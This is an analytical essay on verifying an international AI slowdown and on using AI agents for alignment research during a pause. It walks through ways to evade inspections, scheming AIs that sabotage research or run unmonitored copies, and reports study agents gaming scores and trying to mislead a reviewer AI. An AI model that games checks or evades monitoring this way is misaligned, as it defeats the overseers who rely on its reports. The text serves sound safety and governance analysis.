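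A complete shutdown would be the simplest to verify, because a data centre that draws no power isn't training anything. A slowdown at human level can't be verified this way, since its purpose is to run huge numbers of AIs on alignment research. Inspectors would have to let companies run existing models (inference) while preventing them from using the same chips to train stronger ones.

Training and inference use a data centre differently. For inference, a rack of chips loads a finished model, receives text and sends text back. For training, many racks adjust the model together and exchange long lists of corrections after each step, usually over a fast network between the racks that is separate from the one carrying customers' questions and answers.

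The AI Futures Project proposes refitting data centres so that they can run models but not easily train them. Engineers would remove the fast network and limit the capacity of the remaining one. Suppose the fast network carries 4 terabytes a second for each rack, and the remaining one is limited to 10 megabytes a second, which is enough for text. A full set of training updates for a model with a trillion parameters is about a terabyte, so sending it would take about 28 hours instead of a quarter of a second.

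Developers could respond to a limit on the data moving in and out of each rack by using training methods that need less communication, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model and the racks compare results only occasionally. One reader of the plan estimated from published figures that, under a similar limit, such a method would slow training only about tenfold. That estimate is uncertain because the method had been tested with 20 copies of a much smaller model, and a frontier data centre would need thousands. The limit also hinders legitimate work, since AIs that generate video send out a lot of data and AIs that operate computers or robots take a lot in.

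Inspectors could make cheating harder by regularly erasing each rack's memory and reloading only approved models, which would limit how long a rack could build up training results. This isn't practical yet. In an initial test by Amodo Design, a hardware company working on the plan's tools, one wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A member of the scenario's team suggested moving the permanent storage out of the racks, which might cut the time to under an hour.

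Inspectors could also check what the data centre produces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire that connects the data centre to the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash of the data, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the data later. As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, the inspectors receive only the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data, which may contain business secrets and customers' conversations. The inspectors then choose some records at random, and the operator has to bring these to a sealed facility, where computers check them against the hashes and repeat the calculations. If an approved model would not have given the recorded answers, the data centre was running something else.

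Random sampling reduces the number of records that inspectors need to check. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 5,000 of them gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are in total. In *Fides*, an open-source simulation of these checks, a device hides one training step among legitimate work. Inspectors have about a 46% chance of exposing it in each inspection period and more than a 99.7% chance over ten periods. But the simulated data are much tidier than the traffic in a real data centre.

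Inspectors might use the sealed facility to steal the operator's secrets. Physical isolation could limit any leak to about a thousand bits a second for less than 1% of the data centre's price, according to an estimate cited by the reader who examined the refits. At that speed, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years, but a ten-page description of a new algorithm would take only about four minutes. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats it as a backup for when the technology matures. In the same reader's tests, producing such a proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. A data centre that used 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove only about one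 word in a billion.

Even perfect checks of this kind would leave ways to cheat. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing is ordinary inference, used to run the model's attempts at practice tasks. A company could run these attempts openly in an approved data centre, then train a better model on the results in a small hidden one. Inspectors could not distinguish the approved data centre's work from normal use unless they asked what the attempts were for.

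A strict ban on training would also stop some of the alignment research the slowdown is meant to allow. Researchers have to retrain models to see whether an alignment method works, and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the company mainly trains a series of safer models. Inspectors would probably have to approve individual training runs, limit the computing power each may use, and test whether the new model is more capable than the original. This requires the broader checks that Baker and colleagues describe, which an inference-only refit can't replace.

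### Whether the tools would be ready

According to Astral Codex Ten, the tools for monitoring licensed data centres would take one to two years to prepare. In Plan A, the two governments stop all training for only about six months while they set up inspections, so most of the tools would have to exist before the deal. An all-out effort starting in January 2027 would finish between January 2028 and January 2029, about when Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research.

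The work is behind that schedule. *Fides* reports that Amodo Design graded 17 areas of engineering needed for the network taps and found only four active. Amodo rated most of the others as not started or not on track. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic questions that engineers still need to answer, such as whether splitting the light in an optical cable leaves a strong enough signal for the chips, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration of an inference-only refit and says the field urgently needs more engineers. Most of these tasks don't depend on a treaty, so governments or charities could pay for them now.

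### Finding hidden chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and governments could look for the rest through manufacturers' customer records. A reader of the project's post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes a more detailed estimate from a supplement to the project's scenario. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A long public negotiation could make inspections less reliable by giving China more time to hide chips.

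Smuggling can make the records badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 each, so a regulator would have to notice fairly small consignments.

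These numbers are consistent with the 98.5% estimate. The scenario assumes the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. Even 1.6 million would be 0.8% of that, though this excludes any smuggling after 2025. Many smuggled chips are also presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, whose owners might declare them if Beijing ordered it. But the estimate allows for only 1.5% to go untraced worldwide, and a few more years of smuggling could use up most of that before any government deliberately hid a chip.

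Large hidden data centres need electricity and cooling, which can reveal them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips do the same work with less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as an independent check because company announcements alone are unreliable. A determined government could choose a site that is harder to detect. In one branch of the scenario, China builds its covert project beneath a hydroelectric dam, where the power supply attracts no attention. Many small sites would also be hard to see from space, but they would need more people and be worse for training a single large model.

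The AI Futures Project hopes that AI will make hiding violations much harder. It wants to speed up work on reliable lie detectors and on AI auditors that could search confidential records and report only whether they found a violation. A member of the team estimated about a two-thirds chance of getting such lie detectors during a pause once AI reaches expert level. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse lie detectors. A government that could use them to question officials about a covert project could also use them to question citizens about their politics.

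### How long a covert project would need

The AI Futures Project expects that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because AI research depends on experiments that need chips. The team's best guess is that cutting research computing tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

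If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would progress about 26 times more slowly than a project with all of them (10 to 44 times). But no company has all the world's chips, so the margin over any single developer would be smaller. On the same figures, a developer with a fifth of the chips would progress only about 7.5 times faster than the hidden project.

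The calculation also assumes that the hidden project has to make its own discoveries. If it could instead copy algorithms that others publish, the same chips could do more each year as those algorithms improved. The table gives the time before a fixed number of hidden chips could do as much as a larger number could at the start of the deal. The annual rates of improvement are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

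| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.5% of chips matches the world's initial total | 0.25% of chips matches the world's initial total | 1.5% of chips matches a developer that had 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 10.4 years | 14.8 years | 6.4 years |
| 3x | 3.8 years | 5.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 6x | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |

The middle column corresponds to the scenario's covert project, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Each figure is the number of years that algorithmic progress takes to make up the gap in chips, calculated as the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. For example, a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips starts with a 67x gap, which algorithms improving 3x a year make up in 3.8 years.

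The claim of more than a decade passes this test only if the algorithms available to the hidden project improve by about 1.5x a year or less. Matching the initial total wouldn't by itself produce superintelligence, because it would only put the hidden project where the public ones were when the deal began, about a year away from automating AI research. Its chips would also wear out, and it would struggle to replace them. But it could save years by stealing a finished model. It could also train its own model on the answers of a stronger public one, a technique called distillation. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for better ways to limit what a project can gain from distillation. It also calls for work on whether governments could tell early on that they had prevented theft, because in the scenario they must agree on that before training resumes.

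### Algorithms that need few chips

Algorithms now improve much faster than 1.5x a year. Anthropic's illustration of a normal year assumes they become three times as efficient. METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic implies algorithms are now improving about 2.8 times as fast as before, if they account for half of progress. Combining these rough figures gives about 22x a year (3^2.8), at which a hidden 1.5% would match the initial total in less than a year and a half. AI companies don't publish the rates they see internally, and the AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about how much chip limits would achieve comes from not knowing how fast software will progress.

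Inspectors can do little directly about algorithmic research, because a new algorithm may need only a few people and an experiment too small to reach any sensible inspection threshold. At human level, companies would also be legitimately running millions of AI researchers, which could look for better training methods as easily as for better alignment methods. Either way, every record would show an approved model producing text. Other AIs could read that text for forbidden research, but a reader of the scenario points out that, according to one of its footnotes, a cheat could hide research inside innocent-looking conversations.

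Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by making companies publish their research and by letting regulators forbid dangerous directions. Publication reduces the reward for inventing something, since competitors get it too. Critics reply that being first is still valuable, and that published methods could make models that anyone can download more dangerous. A podcast host interviewing Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, also objected that the right to publish attracts good researchers, as it did to DeepMind and OpenAI in their early years. Dean found this compelling and agreed that the slowdown in algorithms would have to come mostly from regulation.

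A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that regulators could verify a slowdown, and gave a hypothetical example. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that make its model more pleasant to use, and academics notice that the model also seems more capable. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias in a European model and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator talks to its Indian counterpart, several companies have copied the method and nothing terrible has happened, so everyone accepts the method. The commenter thought that this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most.

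If regulation halves the pace of algorithmic progress, as he estimates, algorithms that would normally improve 3x a year improve about 1.7x a year, and the hidden 1.5% of chips in the example match the initial total after 7.6 years. If algorithms would normally improve 22x a year, the hidden chips catch up after only 2.7 years. Plan A needs a decade, so under either assumption regulators would have to slow progress more than he expects, or governments would have to find more of the hidden chips.

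Another reader argued that a covert project might already have enough hardware. A common estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of a quadrillion calculations a second, which a single H100 can roughly match. The reader took 1.5 million H100-equivalents as the middle estimate of what China could hide. By that estimate, the project would have the raw computing power of more than a million brains and would lack only the right algorithm. A member of the team replied that this is a reason to prefer their plan. Because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, it is safer for public projects to advance by adding chips while governments hold algorithms back. The team also accepts that some progress in algorithms is unavoidable, since alignment research will produce it as a side effect.

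This reply is strongest while the shared ceiling on AI capability is rising, because the public projects can then use their extra chips to stay ahead. It is weaker in the mid-2030s, when Plan A holds the ceiling at human level for several years. The public projects would have far more AIs than the covert one, which would help them with defence and detection, but the covert project could keep making its AIs smarter after the public projects had stopped.

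*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* treats how to verify a slowdown as an open question. It asks how much software progress would slow if governments limited only large experiments, and how to encourage algorithms that work well only at a large scale, which a small hidden project couldn't use. If regulators can't slow algorithmic progress enough, it suggests limiting total computing power instead, as Davidson proposed.

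### Evidence that people have to judge

A critic of Plan A argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the plan's main weakness is the people who interpret the inspectors' findings. Somebody has to decide whether a gap in a data centre's accounts is a mistake or a sign of a covert project. The threat to destroy a violator's chips may discourage deliberate cheating, but it can't stop an official from reading ambiguous evidence in the most convenient way. The critic notes that in the scenario's list of possible failures, the monitoring often works but the people in charge explain the warning away.

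Verification is difficult partly for statistical reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance in any year that a country is cheating, and that inspections raise an alarm in 90% of the years when it is and in 5% of the years when it isn't. Only about 49% of alarms would then indicate real cheating. A president deciding whether to seize foreign data centres would want to wait for more evidence, and a cheating country could use the delay. Several independent layers of verification would help. If a second layer with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise to about 94%.

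Agreements can reduce how many judgements people have to make under pressure. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may never find the violation itself, because a guilty country can refuse to cooperate. As with nuclear inspections, governments can treat refusal as a sign of guilt, and an agreement can define it as a violation. Where the same equipment can also switch chips off, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve its use, so that one government can't act on a doubtful alarm or use the inspections to extort concessions.

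Verifying that a company followed a rule does not establish that the rule works. Inspectors might prove that a company trained its model with less than the permitted amount of computing, but the model could still be dangerous because a better algorithm had made the limit too generous. Governments would then have to lower the limit while a company that had followed every rule argued against the change.

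## How the time would be turned into alignment progress

A pause is useful only if researchers spend it learning how to align the smarter AIs that come next. Human-level AIs would do most of the work. A company might run hundreds of thousands of copies on alignment research, under AI control measures. People would set the goals, check the results, and eventually decide whether to let the AIs continue on their own.

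### What the AIs would work on

Many of the experiments would use models deliberately made misaligned. For example, one group of AIs could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, such as steering customers towards a particular supplier, while a second group tried to discover the goal. Because the first group knows the goal, people could score the second group's methods without following every detail. A method that finds the goal in 90 of 100 such models, and rarely flags a harmless one, would be worth trying on models whose goals nobody knows. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that emerge by accident during training, so even a high score wouldn't prove that the method works on those models.

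AIs could also write and run behavioural tests, which put a model in a situation where it might misbehave and record what it does. AIs could write millions of these situations, compared with the few hundred that people can write. The tests have to be convincing enough that a scheming model doesn't recognise them as tests.

Interpretability researchers look for the causes of a model's behaviour inside its network. AIs might find which parts are active when a model lies, then switch those parts off to see whether the lying stops. This evidence is valuable because a model probably has less control over its internal activity than over its answers. People can also check much of it by repeating the experiments.

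The conceptual work is harder to check. It includes working out what evidence would show that an AI much smarter than people is safe, and whether a method that works at human level will still work beyond it. Experiments on existing models can't fully answer these questions, but the decision to end the pause depends on them.

### How human work limits the speed

Suppose an alignment project would take people 100 working days, and AIs can do 80 days of that work 50 times faster. People have to do the other 20 days of work themselves, choosing the question, reading the results and deciding whether to believe them. The AIs finish their part in 1.6 days, so the project takes 21.6 days, about 4.6 times faster than people working alone. Even if the AIs worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than five times faster.

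In general, if people do a share *h* of the work and AIs do the rest *s* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

| Share of the work that people do | AIs 10 times faster | AIs 50 times faster | AIs infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6x | 4.6x | 5x |
| 10% | 5.3x | 8.5x | 10x |
| 5% | 6.9x | 14x | 20x |
| 1% | 9.2x | 34x | 100x |

At a 4.6x speed-up, a six-month pause produces about 28 months' worth of alignment research. Getting five years' worth would require a tenfold speed-up, so people could do no more than about 8% of the work.

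Extra reviewers would help more than faster AIs. In the example, doubling the AIs' speed saves less than a day, while doubling the number of reviewers saves ten days if they can divide their work evenly. A company that expects to pause therefore has reason to train alignment researchers years in advance. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only about ten experienced people when it slows down.

People could also review the work while the AIs continue, and step in only when they find a problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), points out that this would let humans stay involved without holding up the research. But mistakes would spread before anybody caught them. If reviewers need 20 days to find an error, AIs working 50 times faster than people will by then have done further research that would take people 1,000 days, some of it based on the error.

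Experiments take time too. A method that needs half an hour of training can go through 4,320 rounds of improvement in a 90-day pause. If each round takes three days because the misbehaviour appears only during long agent tasks, there is time for 30. More chips would let the AIs try more methods in each round, but wouldn't make the rounds shorter.

### Which results people can check

Research is quickest to check when its results can be scored. Much ordinary AI research is like this, which is one reason to expect AIs to automate it early. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles experimental science, where there may be no single score but people can repeat an experiment or test whether a hypothesis predicts new results. Humanity has a good record of judging such work, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, which people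 can judge only by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy and predictions about the future, where experts' progress has been much less clear.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about the work in between. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even apparently simple alignment tasks contain judgements that people tend to get wrong. An experiment may show that a model told the truth in 10,000 test conversations, but someone then has to judge what this implies about a smarter model with access to a company's servers, and no one can safely run the experiment on that model.

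Scientists usually recover from poor judgement because later experiments reveal their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers will get the same chance, because they might discover their mistake only after releasing a misaligned superintelligence.

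Combining many results is another source of error. Suppose a company starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming. It then gets reassuring results from ten studies, each of which would wrongly reassure it about a scheming model 20% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, that there is a 10% chance this assumption is false, and that the studies would be reassuring whatever the model was like if it were. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a thousand more studies based on the same assumption wouldn't reduce it. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of mistake.)

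They expect AIs to make the problem worse. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a thousand AI researchers may provide little more than one independent opinion. AIs may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't look for. For example, an AI might save a scheming test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Because companies train AIs on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

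### AI researchers on measurable failures

The best evidence that AIs can do alignment research comes from problems with clear scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out partly at Anthropic, AI agents tried to fix ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, and obeying harmful requests disguised as something else. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked the score. The agents shared their results but were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

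A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The score combined three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve on any one of them scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents hadn't known about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the simulated conversations. The failures became less common but didn't disappear. In two comparison runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

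Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of random noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The comparison shows that AIs can cheaply try far more methods than people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they have better ideas.

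In the experiment closest to what a pause requires, a weaker AI aligned a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples. But the score covered only the ten failures, and the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. The AIs in a pause would eventually have to align models much more capable than themselves.

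Even these experiments depended on people to identify the failures and build the tests. Chen and colleagues warn that a new or rare failure might have no test, so agents would have nothing to optimise. They suggest training AIs to predict which failures the next generation will develop, and having AIs turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

### AI researchers on open-ended questions

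Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running the model the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

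The agents did all the engineering, including fixing computing problems and running hundreds of experiments. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other said the agent tried a few methods that failed, then concluded that no method of that kind could work.

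Most of the failures involved judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw almost all the same problems.

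Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Models may have improved since then, although METR still thought in November that AI couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The two studies suggest that AIs can quickly find ways to raise a score that people have chosen, but can't yet be relied on to work out which questions and experiments matter, and a pause would need both skills.

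Day-to-day work at AI companies also still depends on people. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention when the company's researchers used agents in roughly the first half of 2026. This excludes failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main obstacle to faster progress.

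### The main objection

Alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that getting more alignment research from AIs may not help if people can't judge it. He refers to a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible. If people hand alignment to an AI, Wentworth writes, "we would then be The Client, and probably a very ignorant one".

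An ignorant client can't tell a good expert from a confident fraud, and trial and error doesn't help if the client doesn't notice the errors. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to AI to become better at alignment themselves, since even a partial understanding would help them ask better questions.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth adds that this could end in disaster even if the AIs aren't scheming. He thinks the most typical path to disaster starts when a company asks its first transformative AIs how to align superintelligence and gets what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company's alignment team believes the answer because it has experience only with weaker systems, and the company then builds a superintelligence that isn't aligned. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because finding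 an argument that convinces these researchers is easier than solving the problem.

Scheming AIs could deliberately do the same thing, by sabotaging experiments or by doing mediocre work while hiding their best ideas. Carlsmith thinks that AIs capable of taking control from people would probably also be capable of excellent alignment research, because they would need to align their own successors. So a scheming AI might solve part of the problem and hide the solution, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt has warned that AIs writing most of a company's code could secretly run unmonitored copies of themselves on its computers.

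There is already mild evidence of this behaviour. When Chen and colleagues checked 1,601 attempts by their agents, they found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases the agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals, for example by planning to disguise a copy of the test as ordinary training data. None of the results that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But they found the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning. These agents, they note, weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, but a scheming AI would be.

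### Replies to the objection

One answer is that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. In a review beneath Wentworth's first essay, a reader argues that if this weren't true, somebody who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else of it. The reader thinks delegating alignment could work if a developer moved one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal, and had strong protection against deception, but agrees with Wentworth that a reckless company might simply ask its own AI whether its plan was safe and then go ahead.

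The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues partly supports this reply. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, even though the agents couldn't correct them. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and one reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. And because both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether the harsher reviewers would have recognised a good one.

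Carlsmith accepts that checking the AIs' research is a serious problem, but thinks people can solve it in stages. They would first automate the empirical research they can already judge, then use that labour to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, AIs could run thousands of experiments on how well a model's honesty on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. They could also test whether people judge difficult research better when two AIs argue for and against it. He thinks people only need to get as far as AIs that can safely do alignment research at the level of top experts, without working out how to align superintelligence themselves.

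He also points out that unreliable judgement would slow down other kinds of AI research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubts that this removes alignment's disadvantage, because companies can ultimately measure capability by revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on human judgement and might allow only one attempt. A pause removes some of this disadvantage, because capability research stops while alignment research continues. The disadvantage returns when the pause ends, so methods developed during the pause have to keep working as capability research speeds up again.

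Whether Carlsmith's stages would work depends on whether easier research teaches people to judge harder research. Bowkis and colleagues are doubtful because nobody can confirm that an AI's good judgement has carried over to a new question unless they already know the answer. Splitting a hard question into easy ones doesn't fully solve this, since somebody has to combine the answers, and errors in the separate answers may share a cause.

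Several tests have been proposed to find out whether AIs can be relied on for alignment research. Researchers could give AIs projects that people finished after the models' training data ended, and compare the conclusions. They could ask non-experts to judge work with AI help, then have experts check those judgements. They could also have one team of AIs plant errors in a large collection of research while another team searched for them. Companies could run all these tests before a pause, and a poor result would be a reason not to rely on AIs for the hardest part of the work.

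Carlsmith sees three ways forward given the risk of scheming. Scheming might not arise in the AIs that companies use, researchers might detect and remove it, or researchers might get good research out of AIs that are still scheming. He finds the last option quite scary because people would have to judge each result without trusting the AI that produced it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading advocate of AI control, replied to Wentworth that preventing the first powerful AIs from escaping or sabotaging research clearly deserves a substantial share of safety work, even though it won't solve every problem. The two disagree mostly about how likely early AIs are to scheme and how hard it would be to prevent. A company that pauses has to prepare both for sabotage and for honest AIs that do alignment research badly, since catching saboteurs doesn't make honest AIs better at it.

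### What a company must show before a handoff

Under most versions of the plan, the pause ends with a handoff. Carlsmith uses "handoff" more narrowly than Greenblatt and Larsen do, to mean the point where humans no longer play a meaningful role in making sure that alignment research is safe and good.

A company whose AIs match the best alignment researchers doesn't have to hand the research over to them. People could continue to check the work and choose its direction. As long as people can catch mistakes that the AIs miss, their checks make the research safer, even if they make it slower. The case for a handoff is strongest when the checks no longer catch anything, or when rivals are so close that the delay is more dangerous than the mistakes the checks would prevent.

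Before handing over, the company would need some of its lead left, and good evidence that the AIs aren't scheming and that they do their best on questions whose answers people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues add that the company's estimate of the risk must be accurate as well as low. If it judges the risk to be 2% for each of many AIs, about 2% of them should turn out to be scheming. Nobody can build up a record of checked estimates with superhuman AIs, so the evidence has to come from weaker ones.

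The AIs also have to keep their successors aligned. If they develop ten more generations and each has a 1% chance of becoming misaligned, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If each generation is better at alignment than the last and halves the risk, the total is about 2%. Greenblatt calls the starting point for this second case a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough for each generation to improve on the one before. Aiming for this basin is less demanding than getting everything right before the handoff, but it is very hard to test in advance whether the AIs are in it.

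One approach is to give the AIs gradually longer and more important tasks. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (Clymer, 2025) discusses whether AIs that imitate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, could safely take over research. A varied group of them might notice and correct each other's failures. An imitation might also decide to behave well on every six-month task and then betray people when it was put in charge of building its successor. The discussion treats this as a smaller problem than AIs meeting situations very different from their training, because researchers might be able to detect such a plan. That judgement depends on what future tools can find, and no tool could detect the plan before the handoff if it formed only afterwards.

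In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt argues that it is safest to hand over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed. More capable AIs would do the job better if they were aligned, but they would also be better at deceiving the people who test them.

### Alternatives to a handoff

Carlsmith considers the possibility that no amount of human-level research can solve alignment. Humanity would then have to do without superintelligence, or find better researchers whose values it already understands. Even so, the AIs' work during the pause could help by producing evidence that the problem is too hard and that governments need to continue the pause.

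Human enhancement could produce better researchers by using biology to make people more intelligent. Whole brain emulation could do so by copying the structure of a person's brain into software detailed enough to think as that person does. A company could then run many copies of an emulated alignment researcher at high speed. The copies should start out with roughly human values, so people wouldn't first have to work out how to give an AI such values. Emulation would raise other problems, such as what rights the copies would have and whether the method preserved the person's judgement.

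Carlsmith supports careful work on these options but thinks counting on them would be unwise, because they probably need a long slowdown. Greenblatt and Larsen guess that emulation would take three to five years, assuming an effort that might cost trillions of dollars and use emergency government powers. They suggest first using controlled AIs to find a way to prevent scheming, then using AIs that aren't scheming to develop emulation. This might be easier than a handoff, because people would have to trust the AIs not to sabotage the project, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement about humanity's future.

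Under Plan A's international agreement, a company could also continue the pause, because nobody has to hand over on a particular date. A single company with a short lead doesn't have that option. If its evidence is still weak when its rivals are about to catch up, it has to hand over to AIs it doesn't fully trust, keep people in charge while it falls behind, or persuade a government to stop the race.

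### Drifting into a handoff

A handoff could also happen without anybody choosing it. Suppose 20 reviewers can each read five research reports a day, and the AIs produce 100 reports a day in January. If that number doubles every two months, the reviewers can read only one report in eight by July and fewer than one in 60 by the following January. The company hasn't changed any rules and people still sign off on every decision, but they now rely on the AIs to pick out the reports that matter.

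According to OpenAI's figures from mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. One team that held sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments had stopped because attendance had fallen. These changes mostly reflect useful tools, but the same changes in alignment research could gradually leave a company without anyone who understands the evidence behind its decisions.

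Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to scale past the handoff point without a deliberate decision, and to delay the formal handoff too long because they want people to stay involved. People would then keep their titles and their power to approve decisions but understand too little to use that power well. The AIs would effectively be in charge, but nobody would have checked whether they were ready.

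A company could detect this drift by planting known errors in some of the research reports and recording what share its reviewers catch. If the share fell from 80% to 30% over a few months, the company would know that human approval no longer provided much protection. It could then slow the AIs down until its reviewers caught up, or begin testing whether the AIs were ready for a deliberate handoff.

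## Whether companies and governments would spend the time on safety

A pause on training stronger models produces alignment research only if a company assigns much of its AI labour, chips and skilled staff to that research. The company could instead use all of these to earn money or strengthen its position for when training resumes.

The share of its AIs that a company puts on alignment can matter as much as the length of the pause. If alignment research grew in proportion to the number of AIs doing it, a company that put half its AIs on alignment for six months would do as much as one that put a twentieth on it for five years. In practice extra AIs help less than that, because people have to check their work.

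### Where the time could go instead

If companies don't spend the time on safety, they will most likely spend it on products. A company that stops large training runs can use the chips to serve customers, and the engineers who would have prepared the runs can improve its products. Neither would break a promise not to train stronger models.

The company could also prepare for the restart by continuing to buy chips and improve its algorithms through small experiments. After six months, it could train roughly the model it would have been training without the pause, though without what it would have learned from the models in between. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 allows some of this, because smaller-scale research continues while the large run is on hold.

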